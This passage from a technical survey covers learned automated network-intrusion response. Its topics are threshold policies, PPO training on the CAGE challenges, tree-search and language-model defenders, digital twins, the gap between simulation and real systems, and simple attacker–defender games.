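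With more than one response, the proof needs to assume that the alerts satisfy total positivity of order 2 (TP2). This means higher alert counts must be at least as strong evidence of an intrusion as lower ones. If $f(o \mid s)$ is the probability of counts $o$ in state $s$, the ratio $f(o \mid 1)/f(o \mid 0)$ must never fall as $o$ rises. Hammar and Stadler consider this reasonable for the alerts they measured. An attacker who switches off logging would violate the assumption, because unusually few alerts would then be a sign of attack.

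The theorem covers when to act but not which action to take, since the order of responses is fixed. It also assumes the attacker follows a fixed strategy. Hammar's thesis includes a version with an attacker who adapts, which belongs with the game theory covered later.

### Learning the thresholds with T-SPSA

The theorem makes learning much easier, because the defender has to find at most three numbers instead of an action for every possible belief. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, finds them by trial and error in a simulator. "SPSA" stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, an established method for improving several numbers at once from noisy results.

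A hard threshold is awkward to learn because a tiny change usually has no effect on what the defender does. T-SPSA therefore uses a slightly blurred one. With threshold $\alpha$, the probability of stopping is

$$\pi(\text{stop} \mid b) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{b\,(1-\alpha)}{\alpha\,(1-b)}\right)^{-20}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the threshold is 50%, the defender stops about 2% of the time when its belief is 45% and about 98% of the time when its belief is 55%.

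Each round of learning has three steps:

1. The algorithm nudges every threshold up or down by a small amount, choosing the directions at random.
2. It runs one simulated episode with these thresholds and another with every nudge reversed.
3. It moves all the thresholds in the direction that earned more, by an amount that depends on the difference in total reward.

In symbols, if $\theta$ holds the parameters that set the thresholds, $c$ is the size of the nudge and each $\Delta_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the estimated slope for threshold $i$ is

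$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(\theta + c\Delta) - J(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i},$$

where $J$ is the total reward in an episode. One round takes two episodes however many thresholds there are. The method may settle on thresholds that are only better than their near neighbours, so Hammar and Stadler start it several times from different points.

A separate defender was trained against each of three scripted attackers, with 10,000 episodes in every training run. The "novice" guesses passwords and scans noisily, and revoking certificates is enough to stop it. The "experienced" attacker scans more quietly, and stopping it takes two responses. The "expert" does not guess passwords, and stopping it takes all three responses. The simulator's alert probabilities came from counts measured over 21,000 steps on an emulated network of 31 components.

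The learned defenders stopped nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one had begun. They earned almost as much reward as an ideal defender that knows exactly when the intrusion happens. They clearly beat a rule that responds to any alert, and also beat Snort, a widely used detection system, when it dropped traffic according to its own rules. They acted too early more often against the experienced and expert attackers, because the alerts those attackers trigger look much like those from ordinary traffic.

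Hammar and Stadler also compared T-SPSA with three other ways of finding a policy:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | General-purpose reinforcement learning with a neural network | Also close to the best possible policy within an hour, but slower than T-SPSA |
| HSVI | Dynamic programming, which works through the beliefs systematically | Did not settle on a policy in the time measured |
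| Shiryaev's algorithm | Classical change detection with one fixed threshold, here 75% | Lower reward than T-SPSA |

PPO also came close to the best possible policy, so the main gains from T-SPSA are speed and a policy that staff can read. An analyst can check its three thresholds in a way that isn't possible with a neural network.

The results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. Each defender faced the attacker it had trained against, and its number of responses was set to suit that attacker. A real defender doesn't know which attacker it will face or how many responses it will need. Rewards were slightly lower on the emulated network than in simulation, and each check there used only five episodes.

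### Standing down

In this model, blocking the gateway ends the episode, so the defender never has to decide when to reopen it. This omission is typical of the field, where researchers have studied learned de-escalation much less than learned escalation.

Automated response systems have long focused more on choosing a response than on deciding when to lift it. In *Risk-Aware Framework for Activating and Deactivating Policy-Based Response*, Kanoun, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues (2010) treated lifting a response as a separate decision. In a related patent filing, Kanoun, Dubus and colleagues base the decisions to activate and lift a response on the attack's chance of success, its impact and the impact of the response. *Towards a Temporal Response Taxonomy* (2013) still described response systems as limited to choosing a countermeasure, which people then had to follow up and deactivate by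 hand. Many recent learned defenders have a similar emphasis. For example, the defender actions that *DeepStage* gives as examples include disabling accounts, isolating machines and blocking addresses, but not reversing any of these.

Standing down is harder than escalating partly because the evidence for it builds up slowly. In the accounts-office example, an intruder set off an alert in 60% of steps and a clean machine did so in 3.3%. One alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 18, while a quiet step only divides them by 2.4, so four quiet steps are needed to outweigh one alert. If the defender removes a suspicious program and thinks there is a 50% chance that this worked, it needs six quiet steps before its estimated chance of an intruder falls below 1%. If the intruder is stealthy and sets off alerts in only 10% of steps, the defender needs 64 quiet steps.

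Isolation also removes much of the evidence of whether a machine is compromised. An isolated machine can't scan its neighbours even if an intruder is on it, so the absence of scans is little evidence that it's clean. The defender has to examine the machine directly, rebuild it, or reconnect it and watch it closely.

In the simulation from *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, an attacker can carry on from an isolated machine if the defender reconnects it without first removing the attacker or restoring the machine. Isolation makes the attacker's moves to and from the machine fail, but it leaves the attacker's access to the machine intact. The paper adds three actions to the CAGE-2 network: isolating a machine, reconnecting it, and patching it so that attacks on it are less likely to succeed. The reward deducts 0.2 points for isolating a user host, 0.4 for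 an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational machine. Defenders trained with the extra actions performed about as well as those trained on the original network, but the comparison uses total reward, which doesn't show whether they learned to clean a machine before reconnecting it.

An organisation could instead require specific proof before restoring normal operation. *SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) tests this for AI agents that lose their authority to act when data or services they depend on fail. An agent regains its authority only when every condition tied to that incident is met, such as fresh evidence from a trusted source or a confirmed outcome for an interrupted payment. On generated test cases, the premature restoration rate was 0.93%, compared with 5.22% for a method that only re-evaluated its full policy. The rules were handwritten and the cases were not network intrusions, so the figures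 only illustrate the idea. A similar checklist for the order server might require a clean image, new administrator passwords and a closed entry route.

### Two thresholds with a gap

Isolating a workstation interrupts its user's work, and reconnecting it takes staff time and checks. If the same threshold governed both decisions, a defender whose belief that a machine was compromised fluctuated around that threshold would repeatedly isolate and reconnect it.

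Let $G(b)$ be the expected future saving from having the machine isolated instead of connected, before counting the cost $K$ of switching. If the machine is connected, the defender should isolate it only when

$$G(b) > K,$$

and if the machine is already isolated, the defender should reconnect it only when

$$G(b) < -K.$$

In between, neither escalating nor standing down is worth the switching cost, so the defender should keep the current response. As long as $G$ rises with the belief, this gives two thresholds with a gap between them, which closes if switching is free. A thermostat has a similar gap, which keeps it from turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

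Suppose isolation loses 20 euros of service per step, an intruder on a connected machine does 80 euros of damage per step, and the defender expects its belief to stay about the same for ten steps. Then $G(b) = 10\,(80b - 20)$. If switching is free, the defender isolates the machine when its belief is above 25% and reconnects it below 25%. If each switch costs 80 euros, it isolates above 35% and reconnects below 15%. At a belief of 25%, it should then leave the machine as it is, whether isolated or connected, so an optimal policy has to depend on which responses are in force as well as on the belief.

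The gap need not be symmetrical. If reconnecting costs 160 euros because someone has to inspect the machine first, the lower threshold drops to 5% while the upper one stays at 35%. This calculation leaves out later switches. Including them would make the defender slower to isolate a machine, since isolating it now usually means paying to reconnect it later.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) penalises switching in a different task, training a defender to decide how fast an organisation should patch its software within a fixed budget. The penalty grows with the size of each change in the patching rate, whereas earlier work mostly counted how often the policy changed. A similar penalty would suit the response ladder, since going from monitoring straight to blocking a whole office is a bigger change than stopping one program.

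### Recovery thresholds

Some systems avoid long isolation by making the return to service part of the response. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, study a service that runs as several identical copies, or replicas, on separate machines. The defender recovers a replica by replacing its software with a fresh copy, which takes one 60-second step in their tests, while the other replicas keep serving users. If too many replicas are compromised or down at once, the service can no longer guarantee correct answers.

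For each replica, the defender either waits or recovers. A recovery costs 1, and leaving a compromised replica alone costs $\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is at least 1 and sets how much speed matters. The defender should recover the replica when

$$\eta\,b + W_t(b) \ge 1,$$

where $W_t(b)$ is the expected saving in later steps from recovering now. With $\eta = 4$, the threshold would be 25% if recovery brought no later benefit, and 15% if the later benefit were 0.4.

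Many such systems also recover every replica on a fixed schedule, regardless of the evidence. Hammar and Stadler prove that the threshold for recovering a replica early rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches. The replica will soon get fresh software anyway, so recovering it early gains little and the defender should require stronger evidence. Without a schedule, the threshold stays constant.

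The proof again requires alerts to satisfy TP2, and every number of alerts must be possible with or without an intrusion. Attacks, crashes and software updates must each have a nonzero probability in every step, and the probabilities of an attack and an update must sum to at most one. A compromised replica must also be sufficiently more likely to crash than a healthy one. Hammar and Stadler note that if TP2 fails, a threshold policy may still be close to optimal, but without a guarantee.

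They tested the system, called TOLERANCE, against ten types of intrusion. These are the averages with three replicas at the start and a scheduled recovery every 15 steps:

| Policy | Time with correct service | Steps from compromise to recovery | Steps spent on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Scheduled recovery only | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Scheduled recovery, with a new replica after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
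| No recovery | 8% | 1,000 | 0% |

TOLERANCE recovered compromised replicas about four times as fast as the fixed schedule, but made roughly 40% more recoveries. How good a trade this is depends on how much each recovery interrupts users. The better service can't be attributed to the thresholds alone, because TOLERANCE also decides when to add replicas. The fixed schedule already kept the service correct 99% of the time when it started with nine replicas.

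Knowing that the best policy consists of thresholds makes the search smaller, but the search can still fail. With a scheduled recovery every 25 steps, there are 24 thresholds to learn, one for each step in between. Three search methods reached an average cost of 0.18 or 0.19, about the same as an exact method that took more than twelve hours. Plain SPSA, the method behind T-SPSA, did much worse at 0.77, and Hammar and Stadler suspect poorly chosen settings. With no schedule and a single threshold, SPSA reached 0.20, against 0.15 or 0.16 for the other three.

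An attacker can also exploit a threshold by setting off many false alerts, which push the belief over the threshold and make the defender repeatedly recover healthy replicas. Hammar and Stadler name this as a weakness of TOLERANCE. Fixing it requires a model in which the attacker knows the defender's policy and plans around it.

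## Training a defender in simulation and testing it on real systems

The threshold policies for the gateway and the replicas had at most 24 parameters to learn. In CAGE-2, the defender chooses among 145 actions on a network of 13 machines, and no known theorem reduces the best policy to a short list of thresholds. Most researchers therefore train a neural network, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the general-purpose method that came close to T-SPSA on the gateway problem. They train it in a simulator, so a good score does not establish that the policy would work on real machines.

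### One training run

In *Ask the Expert*, for example, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained PPO defenders on CAGE-2 for 300,000 steps each.

The defender has two neural networks. The policy network takes the latest observation and gives a probability for each of the 145 actions. The value network takes the same observation and estimates $V(o)$, the discounted total reward still to come. Both start with random parameters.

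An episode lasts 100 steps. At each step the program draws an action from the policy's probabilities. The simulator carries it out along with the attacker's move, then returns a new observation and a reward. In an early episode the defender might restore a machine that was never compromised, put a decoy where the attacker never goes, and lose 10 points a step once the attacker starts disrupting the operational server.

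After 2,048 steps, or about twenty episodes, the program stops collecting data and calculates how much better or worse each step went than the value network had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

The credit for an action, known as its advantage, adds up these prediction errors from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

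The number λ works like a second discount factor and is often set to 0.95. PPO then adjusts the policy network's parameters θ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's new probability with its old one. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Martinez and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If restoring the server had a probability of 10% and turned out well, raising that probability above 12% in this round would not improve the objective further. The change is limited because the old policy collected the data, and that data is a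 poor guide to how a very different policy would do. The objective uses the smaller of the two terms, so PPO can still correct a change in the wrong direction when the ratio is outside these limits.

The program goes through the 2,048 steps six times in batches of 128, making 96 small adjustments. It also trains the value network to predict better, and adds a small bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Then it discards the data and collects more with the new policy. A run of 300,000 steps takes about 146 such rounds and 3,000 episodes.

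To evaluate a defender, Martinez and colleagues stopped the learning, had the policy always take its most probable action, and ran 20 fresh episodes. Against the B-line attacker, the average loss with plain PPO fell from 89.7 points after 100,000 steps to 21.5 after 300,000. The fresh episodes had new random events but the same network and attacker as in training.

### Credit for an early isolation

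If the defender isolates the accounts-office workstation at 09:06 and the intruder never reaches the order server, the reward includes only the penalty for isolating the machine. The learner can estimate the loss it avoided only from other episodes in which it waited.

A good value network solves much of this problem. If it has learned that two alerts from a workstation usually precede a loss of 30 points, and that isolation cuts the expected loss to 5, then an isolation with a penalty of 1 produces a prediction error of about −1 − 5 + 30 = +24, and the action gets credit immediately. Early in training, the value network hasn't learned this yet, so credit has to come from the losses themselves. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a loss 20 steps later counts for 29% of its size, and one 50 steps later for less than 5%. Setting λ to 1 would raise the weight at 50 steps to about 60%, but the isolation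 would then also get credit or blame for everything else that happened in those 50 steps.

Much of what happens in a simulated episode is luck. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, ran a leading CAGE-4 defender repeatedly through the same scenarios, changing only the random draws that pick its actions. Its total score per episode had a standard deviation of 59 points. If an early action were worth 5 points, a simple comparison of episodes with and without it would need more than a thousand of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

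The value network also receives the same observations whether the isolated workstation was compromised or clean, so its estimate averages over the two cases. The reward covers the whole computer network, so if the defender blocks an office while a colleague's machine recovers and a server is compromised, the three effects are added into one number.

### The CAGE contests

TTCP released the first CAGE challenge in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. Both tested defenders on a small company network against the B-line and Meander attackers and one that does nothing. According to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), Mindrake won the first challenge and a team from Cardiff University won the second, both with hierarchical PPO.

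*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes Mindrake's version, in which the team trained one PPO policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third only to choose between them. The design suits a contest with two known attackers, but it would have no policy trained against a third kind.

These are average scores for some of the entries, where zero is perfect. The CAGE-2 figures are midpoints of the ranges that Kiely and colleagues give:

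| Entry | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1 winner | −2.8 | −8.1 | −2.7 | −4.6 |
| CAGE-2 winner (hierarchical PPO with some fixed rules) | −3.5 | −13.8 | −5.6 | −16.6 |
| CAGE-2 runner-up (many PPO policies that vote) | −3.5 | −11.4 | −6.5 | −19.4 |
| A CAGE-2 entry with a single PPO policy | −4.8 | −17.2 | −8.0 | −22.9 |

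The two contests' scores aren't comparable, since CAGE-1 had only 54 actions. The averages also don't support the inference in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the CAGE-1 winners' account, that the operational server was on average never compromised. The paper's reason is that each step of compromise would have lost 10 points, but one such step in every five episodes would add only 2 points to the average loss.

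In CAGE-2, very different behaviour led to similar scores. The winner mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it gained root access. The runner-up relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to place and usually delay the attacker by at least two. The hierarchical design did not guarantee success, as another hierarchical entry lost about 58 points against Meander in 100 steps.

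The third challenge, released in September 2022, moved to a network of drones with several defenders. CAGE-4 returned to an enterprise network, with nine subnets, five defenders and episodes of 500 steps. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it specifically to test whether defenders could learn to work as a team, as they explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (April 2025).

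Handwritten rules did better than learned policies. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) reports the organisers' figures, in which the best rule-based entry scored −113 on average and the best team of learners −193, with standard deviations of 35 and 84. Silva attributes the result to knowledge that the rules contained and the learners didn't reliably discover. The rules avoided invalid actions, filtered out uninformative events, opened and closed traffic between zones to suit the phase of the simulated mission, and removed programs and restored machines selectively. An engineer can write such rules down directly, but a learner has to find them through trial and error in long episodes while its four teammates are also changing their behaviour.

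Selective restoring may have mattered most. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every restore a defender orders, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. It accounted for 41% of the points lost by KEEP, the leading team of learners, or nearly 80 points per episode. That is about as large as the gap between KEEP and the best rules. The rules presumably lost some points for restores too, so the penalty can't explain the whole gap.

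A later defender, H-MARL Expert, scored about −130. It uses an expert's rule to choose among learned policies for tasks such as investigation and recovery, so handwritten knowledge helped here as well. In a direct comparison, it lost 51 fewer points than KEEP, and Rice and colleagues attribute 40 of them to the restore penalty.

They also retrained KEEP from scratch three times, after fixing faults in how its training code used random numbers. The three defenders scored between −190 and −317, and only one came close to the published score. A single trained defender is therefore little evidence of how well its training method works. Hicks and colleagues require several independent training runs for a statistically valid result.

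### Searching for each action

A defender can also skip training and compute each action as it is needed. The one CAGE-2 entry that did this scored lowest and was too slow to finish the evaluation. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) uses a planner called C-POMCP to make this approach competitive.

The planner keeps a large set of guesses at the true state of the network, which together represent its belief. Before each action it runs many simulated futures from these guesses and arranges them in a tree, where each branch is a sequence of actions and observations. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

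$$\hat J + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $\hat J$ is the average total reward found on the branch so far, $N$ is the number of visits to it and $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number to the branch above. The second term is large for branches with few visits, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first good option.

With 145 possible actions, such a tree grows too fast to be useful. C-POMCP prunes it with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables in the network affect which others. It drops actions that can't improve the outcome, such as starting a decoy that is already running, restoring a machine that it believes is clean, or analysing one that it already believes is compromised. This makes the tree 90–95% smaller. The table gives average scores over 100 steps:

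| Method | Training time | Time per decision | B-line | Meander | B-line, changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's PPO | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 seconds | −13.7 | −17.2 | −429 |
| C-POMCP | None | 30 seconds | −13.3 | −16.1 | −13.3 |
| The same search without the causal graph | None | 30 seconds | −29.5 | −44.3 | −29.5 |

On the original network, the planner and the learned policy perform about equally well. The averages come from three random seeds, and Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. The last column shows the results after they rearranged the machines within the user and enterprise subnets. Cardiff's policy performed very badly on these new layouts because it had learned to defend one particular layout.

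The comparison favours the planner in one respect, because its model of the network and the attacker comes from the simulator's source code. On a real network, someone would have to build that model, and errors in it would affect every decision. The planner's scores for the changed layouts are identical to its scores for the original layout, including the standard deviations, so they may come from the same runs.

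With exact pruning, C-POMCP's choices provably approach the optimal ones as search time grows. Exact pruning is too hard to compute, so the tested version approximates it. Half a minute per decision is acceptable if the alternative is an analyst reading logs, but it would be slow against an attacker who moves between machines in seconds. When the planner had only a twentieth of a second to search, its average loss against B-line rose to 25 points.

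A learned policy can benefit from an explicit model too. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) formulates the challenge as a POMDP and uses a modified form of PPO to train a defender that also outperforms Cardiff's entry.

### Language models as planner and as adviser

Two studies from October 2026 combine language models with reinforcement learning. One uses the language model to make decisions during the attack, while the other uses it only to help with training.

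Doppalapudi and colleagues split the defender in Cyberwheel into a planner, which picks a subnet to concentrate on every five steps, and an executor, which picks an action within it at every step. They trained both parts with PPO, separately for each network size. Then they replaced first the planner and then both parts with a language model that had no training for the task. Their best model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 and far from the strongest now available. These are the percentages of steps in which the attacker disrupted its target:

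| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama and PPO | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama and Llama | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Changing only the planner improved results on the two larger networks but made them much worse on the smallest. On the largest network, three different language models produced identical results when used as planners. Better planning seems to have made no difference there because the PPO executor couldn't use it. When Llama was both planner and executor, the attacker almost never reached its goal and moved to a new machine in 1.0–1.4% of steps, compared with 5–18% under PPO.

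Smaller models did much worse. With a 3-billion-parameter model in both roles, the attacker disrupted its target in 14% of steps on the largest network. Specialised training in cybersecurity didn't reliably help. With one 70-billion-parameter security model, the share of disrupted steps rose from 0.05% on the smallest network to 11.6% on the largest.

The study shows that a capable language model can defend networks of very different sizes without retraining, which the PPO defenders could not do. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because each configuration ran for 20 episodes with one common random seed, and a better-trained PPO defender might have closed some of the gap. The reported rates also ignore mistaken isolations, so a defender that cut off half the network would still score very well. Language-model defenders have done less well in other simulators. Silva cites a 2025 study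 in which they scored about −2,900 on CAGE-4, fifteen times the loss of the best learners.

Martinez and colleagues kept the language model out of the finished defender because they consider it too slow and too hard to trust for live decisions. During training, their program stores the moments when an intrusion has just spread to a new machine. After 20 rounds of ordinary PPO, and every ten rounds after that, it sends up to 20 of these moments to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and requests a recommended action for each machine. It consults the model only about 13 times in a run of 300,000 steps. When the defender later takes the recommended action in a similar situation, it receives a bonus of 0.01 points, and related actions earn less. The bonus is a tenth of the penalty for one compromised host in CAGE-2, so bad advice can do little damage.

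| Contest and attacker | Early score: PPO alone | Early score: with advice | Final score: PPO alone | Final score: with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1, B-line | −80.5 | −59.6 | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE-1, Meander | −36.8 | −27.9 | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE-2, B-line | −89.7 | −61.3 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE-2, Meander | −139.9 | −98.8 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The early scores were taken after 100,000 training steps (75,000 in the first row) and the final scores after 300,000. The advice clearly speeds up learning, which fits the credit assignment problem, since the bonus arrives in the same step as the action. By the end of training, the gain is modest in three of the four cases, and all four final scores are worse than the contest winners' scores, though the winners may have trained for much longer. The method also depends on a breakdown of the reward that only a simulator offers. The program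 reads the list of compromised machines in this breakdown to know when an intrusion has spread.

### A digital twin as data source and test

A simulator needs probabilities, such as how many alerts to expect in half a minute of normal work and how many during a password attack. One way to get them is from a *digital twin*, a working copy of a real network on which researchers can run real attacks and responses. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, presents an open-source platform that builds such twins and uses them in a loop:

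1. From a description of the real network, the platform builds a copy that runs the same software in containers, which are lightweight packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. It imitates network delays and lost packets too.
2. Automated clients arrive at random and use the services, while automated attackers scan the network, guess passwords and exploit known vulnerabilities. The platform records the alerts and logs.
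3. From these records it estimates how likely each number of alerts is with and without an intrusion, and how the network's state changes after each action.
4. A simulator draws alerts and state changes from the estimated probabilities, and the defender trains in it.
5. The trained defender then runs on the twin, where it receives alerts as they occur and its actions change real software. If the results disappoint, the platform collects more data and the training starts again.

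Training on the twin itself would take too long, as it would on Le and Stadler's plant, because a single attack or reconfiguration can take several minutes on the twin but only milliseconds in the simulator.

Hammar tested the approach on four tasks, including blocking traffic at a gateway, moving servers between network zones and recovering compromised replicas. The learned policies did slightly worse on the digital twin than in the simulator, but they clearly outperformed fixed rules based on a 75% belief threshold or on alerts from the detection system Snort.

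How much can a wrong model matter? Hammar proves that if the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most α in total, the error in the predicted reward is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma\,\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where β is the largest reward or penalty in one step. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 points, yet a model that is off by just 0.01 could have an error of up to 99.

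In a more encouraging experiment, Hammar changed the simulator's assumed probability of a successful intrusion while keeping it at 1% on the twin. The simulator's reward predictions became noticeably wrong, but the policies trained in it did almost as well on the twin as before. A defender can still recognise an attack from its alerts even if it has a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed. Errors in the alert probabilities could be more harmful, but Hammar didn't vary those probabilities.

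The twin supplies the data for the simulator and is also where the policies are tested. The small gap between results in the simulator and on the twin shows that the simulator models the twin well. How well the twin models a company's network depends on how closely its automated clients and attackers resemble real people. Hammar did not test the policies in production, for safety and operational reasons, and says further study is needed to find out how they would perform there.

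### What simulators leave out

In guidance published in April 2026, Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from turning the defender's job into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. They think these gaps limit the field more than its learning algorithms do.

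Most simulators model people poorly. Simulated attackers usually follow a fixed script, and policies trained against one tend to fail when attackers behave differently. If legitimate users are missing or behave too regularly, the defender can learn, without losing reward, to stop attacks in ways that would disrupt normal work. In the cyber-range test by Nyberg and colleagues, for example, the policy trained without false alerts did worse than no defence.

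Simulators can also misrepresent time. In many, the attacker, the users and the defender take turns, and every action lasts one step. On a real network they all act at once, a scan may take seconds and a rebuild hours, and the effects of an action can be delayed. Hicks and colleagues warn that the order of turns alone affects what a defender learns. They also question training in short episodes that each start afresh, because some intruders wait for months before they act. A defender trained on 100-step episodes has no opportunity to learn about such intruders.

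Some simulators give the defender information that no monitoring tool could provide, such as a list of compromised machines. Others reduce each machine to a single bit, although an analyst would have logs and alert details. The guidance recommends building the defender's observations from the output of real detection tools, as Cyberwheel does, and checking simplified simulators against real software before relying on them.

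Real networks also change as staff add machines and move services, and Cardiff's policy coped badly with such changes. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes one remedy, in which a neural network condenses a computer network of any size into a fixed-length summary and the defender chooses from a fixed list of actions. A PPO defender built this way can move to a network of a different size without retraining. It was tested in CAGE-4, so it addresses changes in the network but not the other gaps between simulation and real systems.

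### Tests outside simulation

Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, the British defence research programme behind Yawning Titan, has come closer to real systems than most. It developed four environments of increasing realism. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator, and PrimAITE is a more detailed one. Imaginary Yak runs on containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE uses virtual machines and physical hardware.

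One of the programme's aims was to train a defender in PrimAITE and transfer it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues relay a report that the transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering to overcome differences between the two. They give no scores, so it's unclear how much of its performance the defender kept. Researchers in the programme have also concluded that autonomous defence is feasible on "representative" networks. That is stronger evidence than a simulator can provide, but these networks have no staff whose work would be disrupted by the defender's mistakes.

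There is no documented case of a live network running a response policy learned by reinforcement learning. Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of none, three years after CSET had found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. A company or a military could be using one without disclosing it. Many organisations already automate responses with playbooks, which are rules people write in advance to isolate or rebuild a machine when a known attack pattern appears, without waiting for a person.

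## Planning against an attacker who adapts

A playbook that always isolates a machine after the same attack pattern is predictable, and so is a learned policy that always takes its most probable action. An attacker who works out the rule can stay just short of triggering it. B-line and Meander, the scripted attackers in the CAGE contests, never try this, so a good score against them is weak evidence that a defender would do well against an attacker who studies its behaviour. In a game-theoretic model, the attacker has its own goals and choices, and the aim is to find a defence that still works when the attacker chooses well.

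### A game with two choices on each side

Take the accounts-office workstation again. An intruder has a stolen password for it and can attack now or stay quiet. The defender can isolate the machine or wait. Each side has to choose without seeing the other's choice. These are the defender's losses in points:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Defender isolates | 3 | 5 |
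| Defender waits | 10 | 0 |

Isolation loses the defender fewer points during an attack because removing an intruder's foothold has some value to the defender. We assume for now that the game is *zero-sum*, meaning the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

If the defender always isolates, the attacker does best by staying quiet, and the defender loses 5. If the defender always waits, the attacker attacks and the defender loses 10. Suppose instead that the defender isolates with probability $x$. Its expected loss is then

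$$3x + 10(1-x) = 10 - 7x \;\text{ against an attack,} \qquad 5x \;\text{ against a quiet attacker.}$$

The attacker will pick whichever loss is larger, so the defender wants to make the larger of the two as small as possible. This happens when they are equal, at $x = 5/6$, where the loss is 25/6, or about 4.17 points. The same reasoning for the attacker gives an attack probability $y$ at which isolating and waiting lose the same number of points. Solving $5 - 2y = 10y$ gives $y = 5/12$. Neither side can do better by changing only its own probability, so the pair is an equilibrium. The loss at this equilibrium, 4.17 points, is called the value of the game.

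Randomising helps because even the best fixed choice has a worst-case loss of 5. By waiting one time in six, the defender avoids some needless disruption, and the attacker can't take advantage because it can't predict when the defender will wait, even if it knows the probability.

Suppose needless isolation loses 8 points instead of 5, perhaps because the workstation also runs payroll. The defender then isolates less often, with probability 2/3, and the attacker attacks more often, with probability 8/15. The value rises to 5.33. In general, if needless isolation loses $D$ points, the defender isolates with probability $10/(7+D)$ and the attacker attacks with probability $D/(7+D)$.

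### What the attacker wants and what it can see

The zero-sum assumption is doubtful in the right-hand column, where a quiet attacker gains 5 points if the defender isolates a machine unnecessarily. A saboteur might well welcome that disruption, but a thief who wants customer data gains nothing when a clerk loses an afternoon of work.

Suppose a thief gains 10 points from an undisturbed attack, loses 5 if the defender isolates the machine (because the attack exposes the thief's tools), and gets nothing from staying quiet. If the defender isolates with probability $x$, attacking is worthwhile only when $10(1-x) - 5x > 0$, or $x < 2/3$. In equilibrium the defender therefore isolates with probability 2/3. The thief still attacks with probability 5/12, because that probability depends only on the defender's losses.

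If the loss from needless isolation rises to 8 points, the attack probability rises to 8/15 as before, but the isolation probability stays at 2/3. In the zero-sum game, the isolation probability fell from 5/6 to 2/3 only because that game assumes the attacker gains from disruption. A zero-sum model can therefore be misleading about how a defender should respond when disruption becomes more harmful.

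The assumption does provide a guarantee. A defender that isolates with probability 5/6 loses at most 4.17 points on average, whatever the attacker wants. A defender that assumes the attacker is a thief and isolates with probability 2/3 could lose an average of 5.33 points if that guess is wrong.

So far both sides have chosen simultaneously. In *Stackelberg* play, the defender commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it before choosing. If the defender commits to isolating slightly more than two times in three, the thief does better by staying quiet than by attacking, and the defender loses about 3.33 points instead of 4.17. In the zero-sum game, the value is 4.17 with or without commitment.

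This calculation assumes that the attacker observes the probabilities but not the outcome. If the attacker could see whether the machine was isolated before choosing, randomising would no longer help and the defender would again lose 5. Deterrence also requires the attacker to understand the policy, which is hard when the policy is a neural network.

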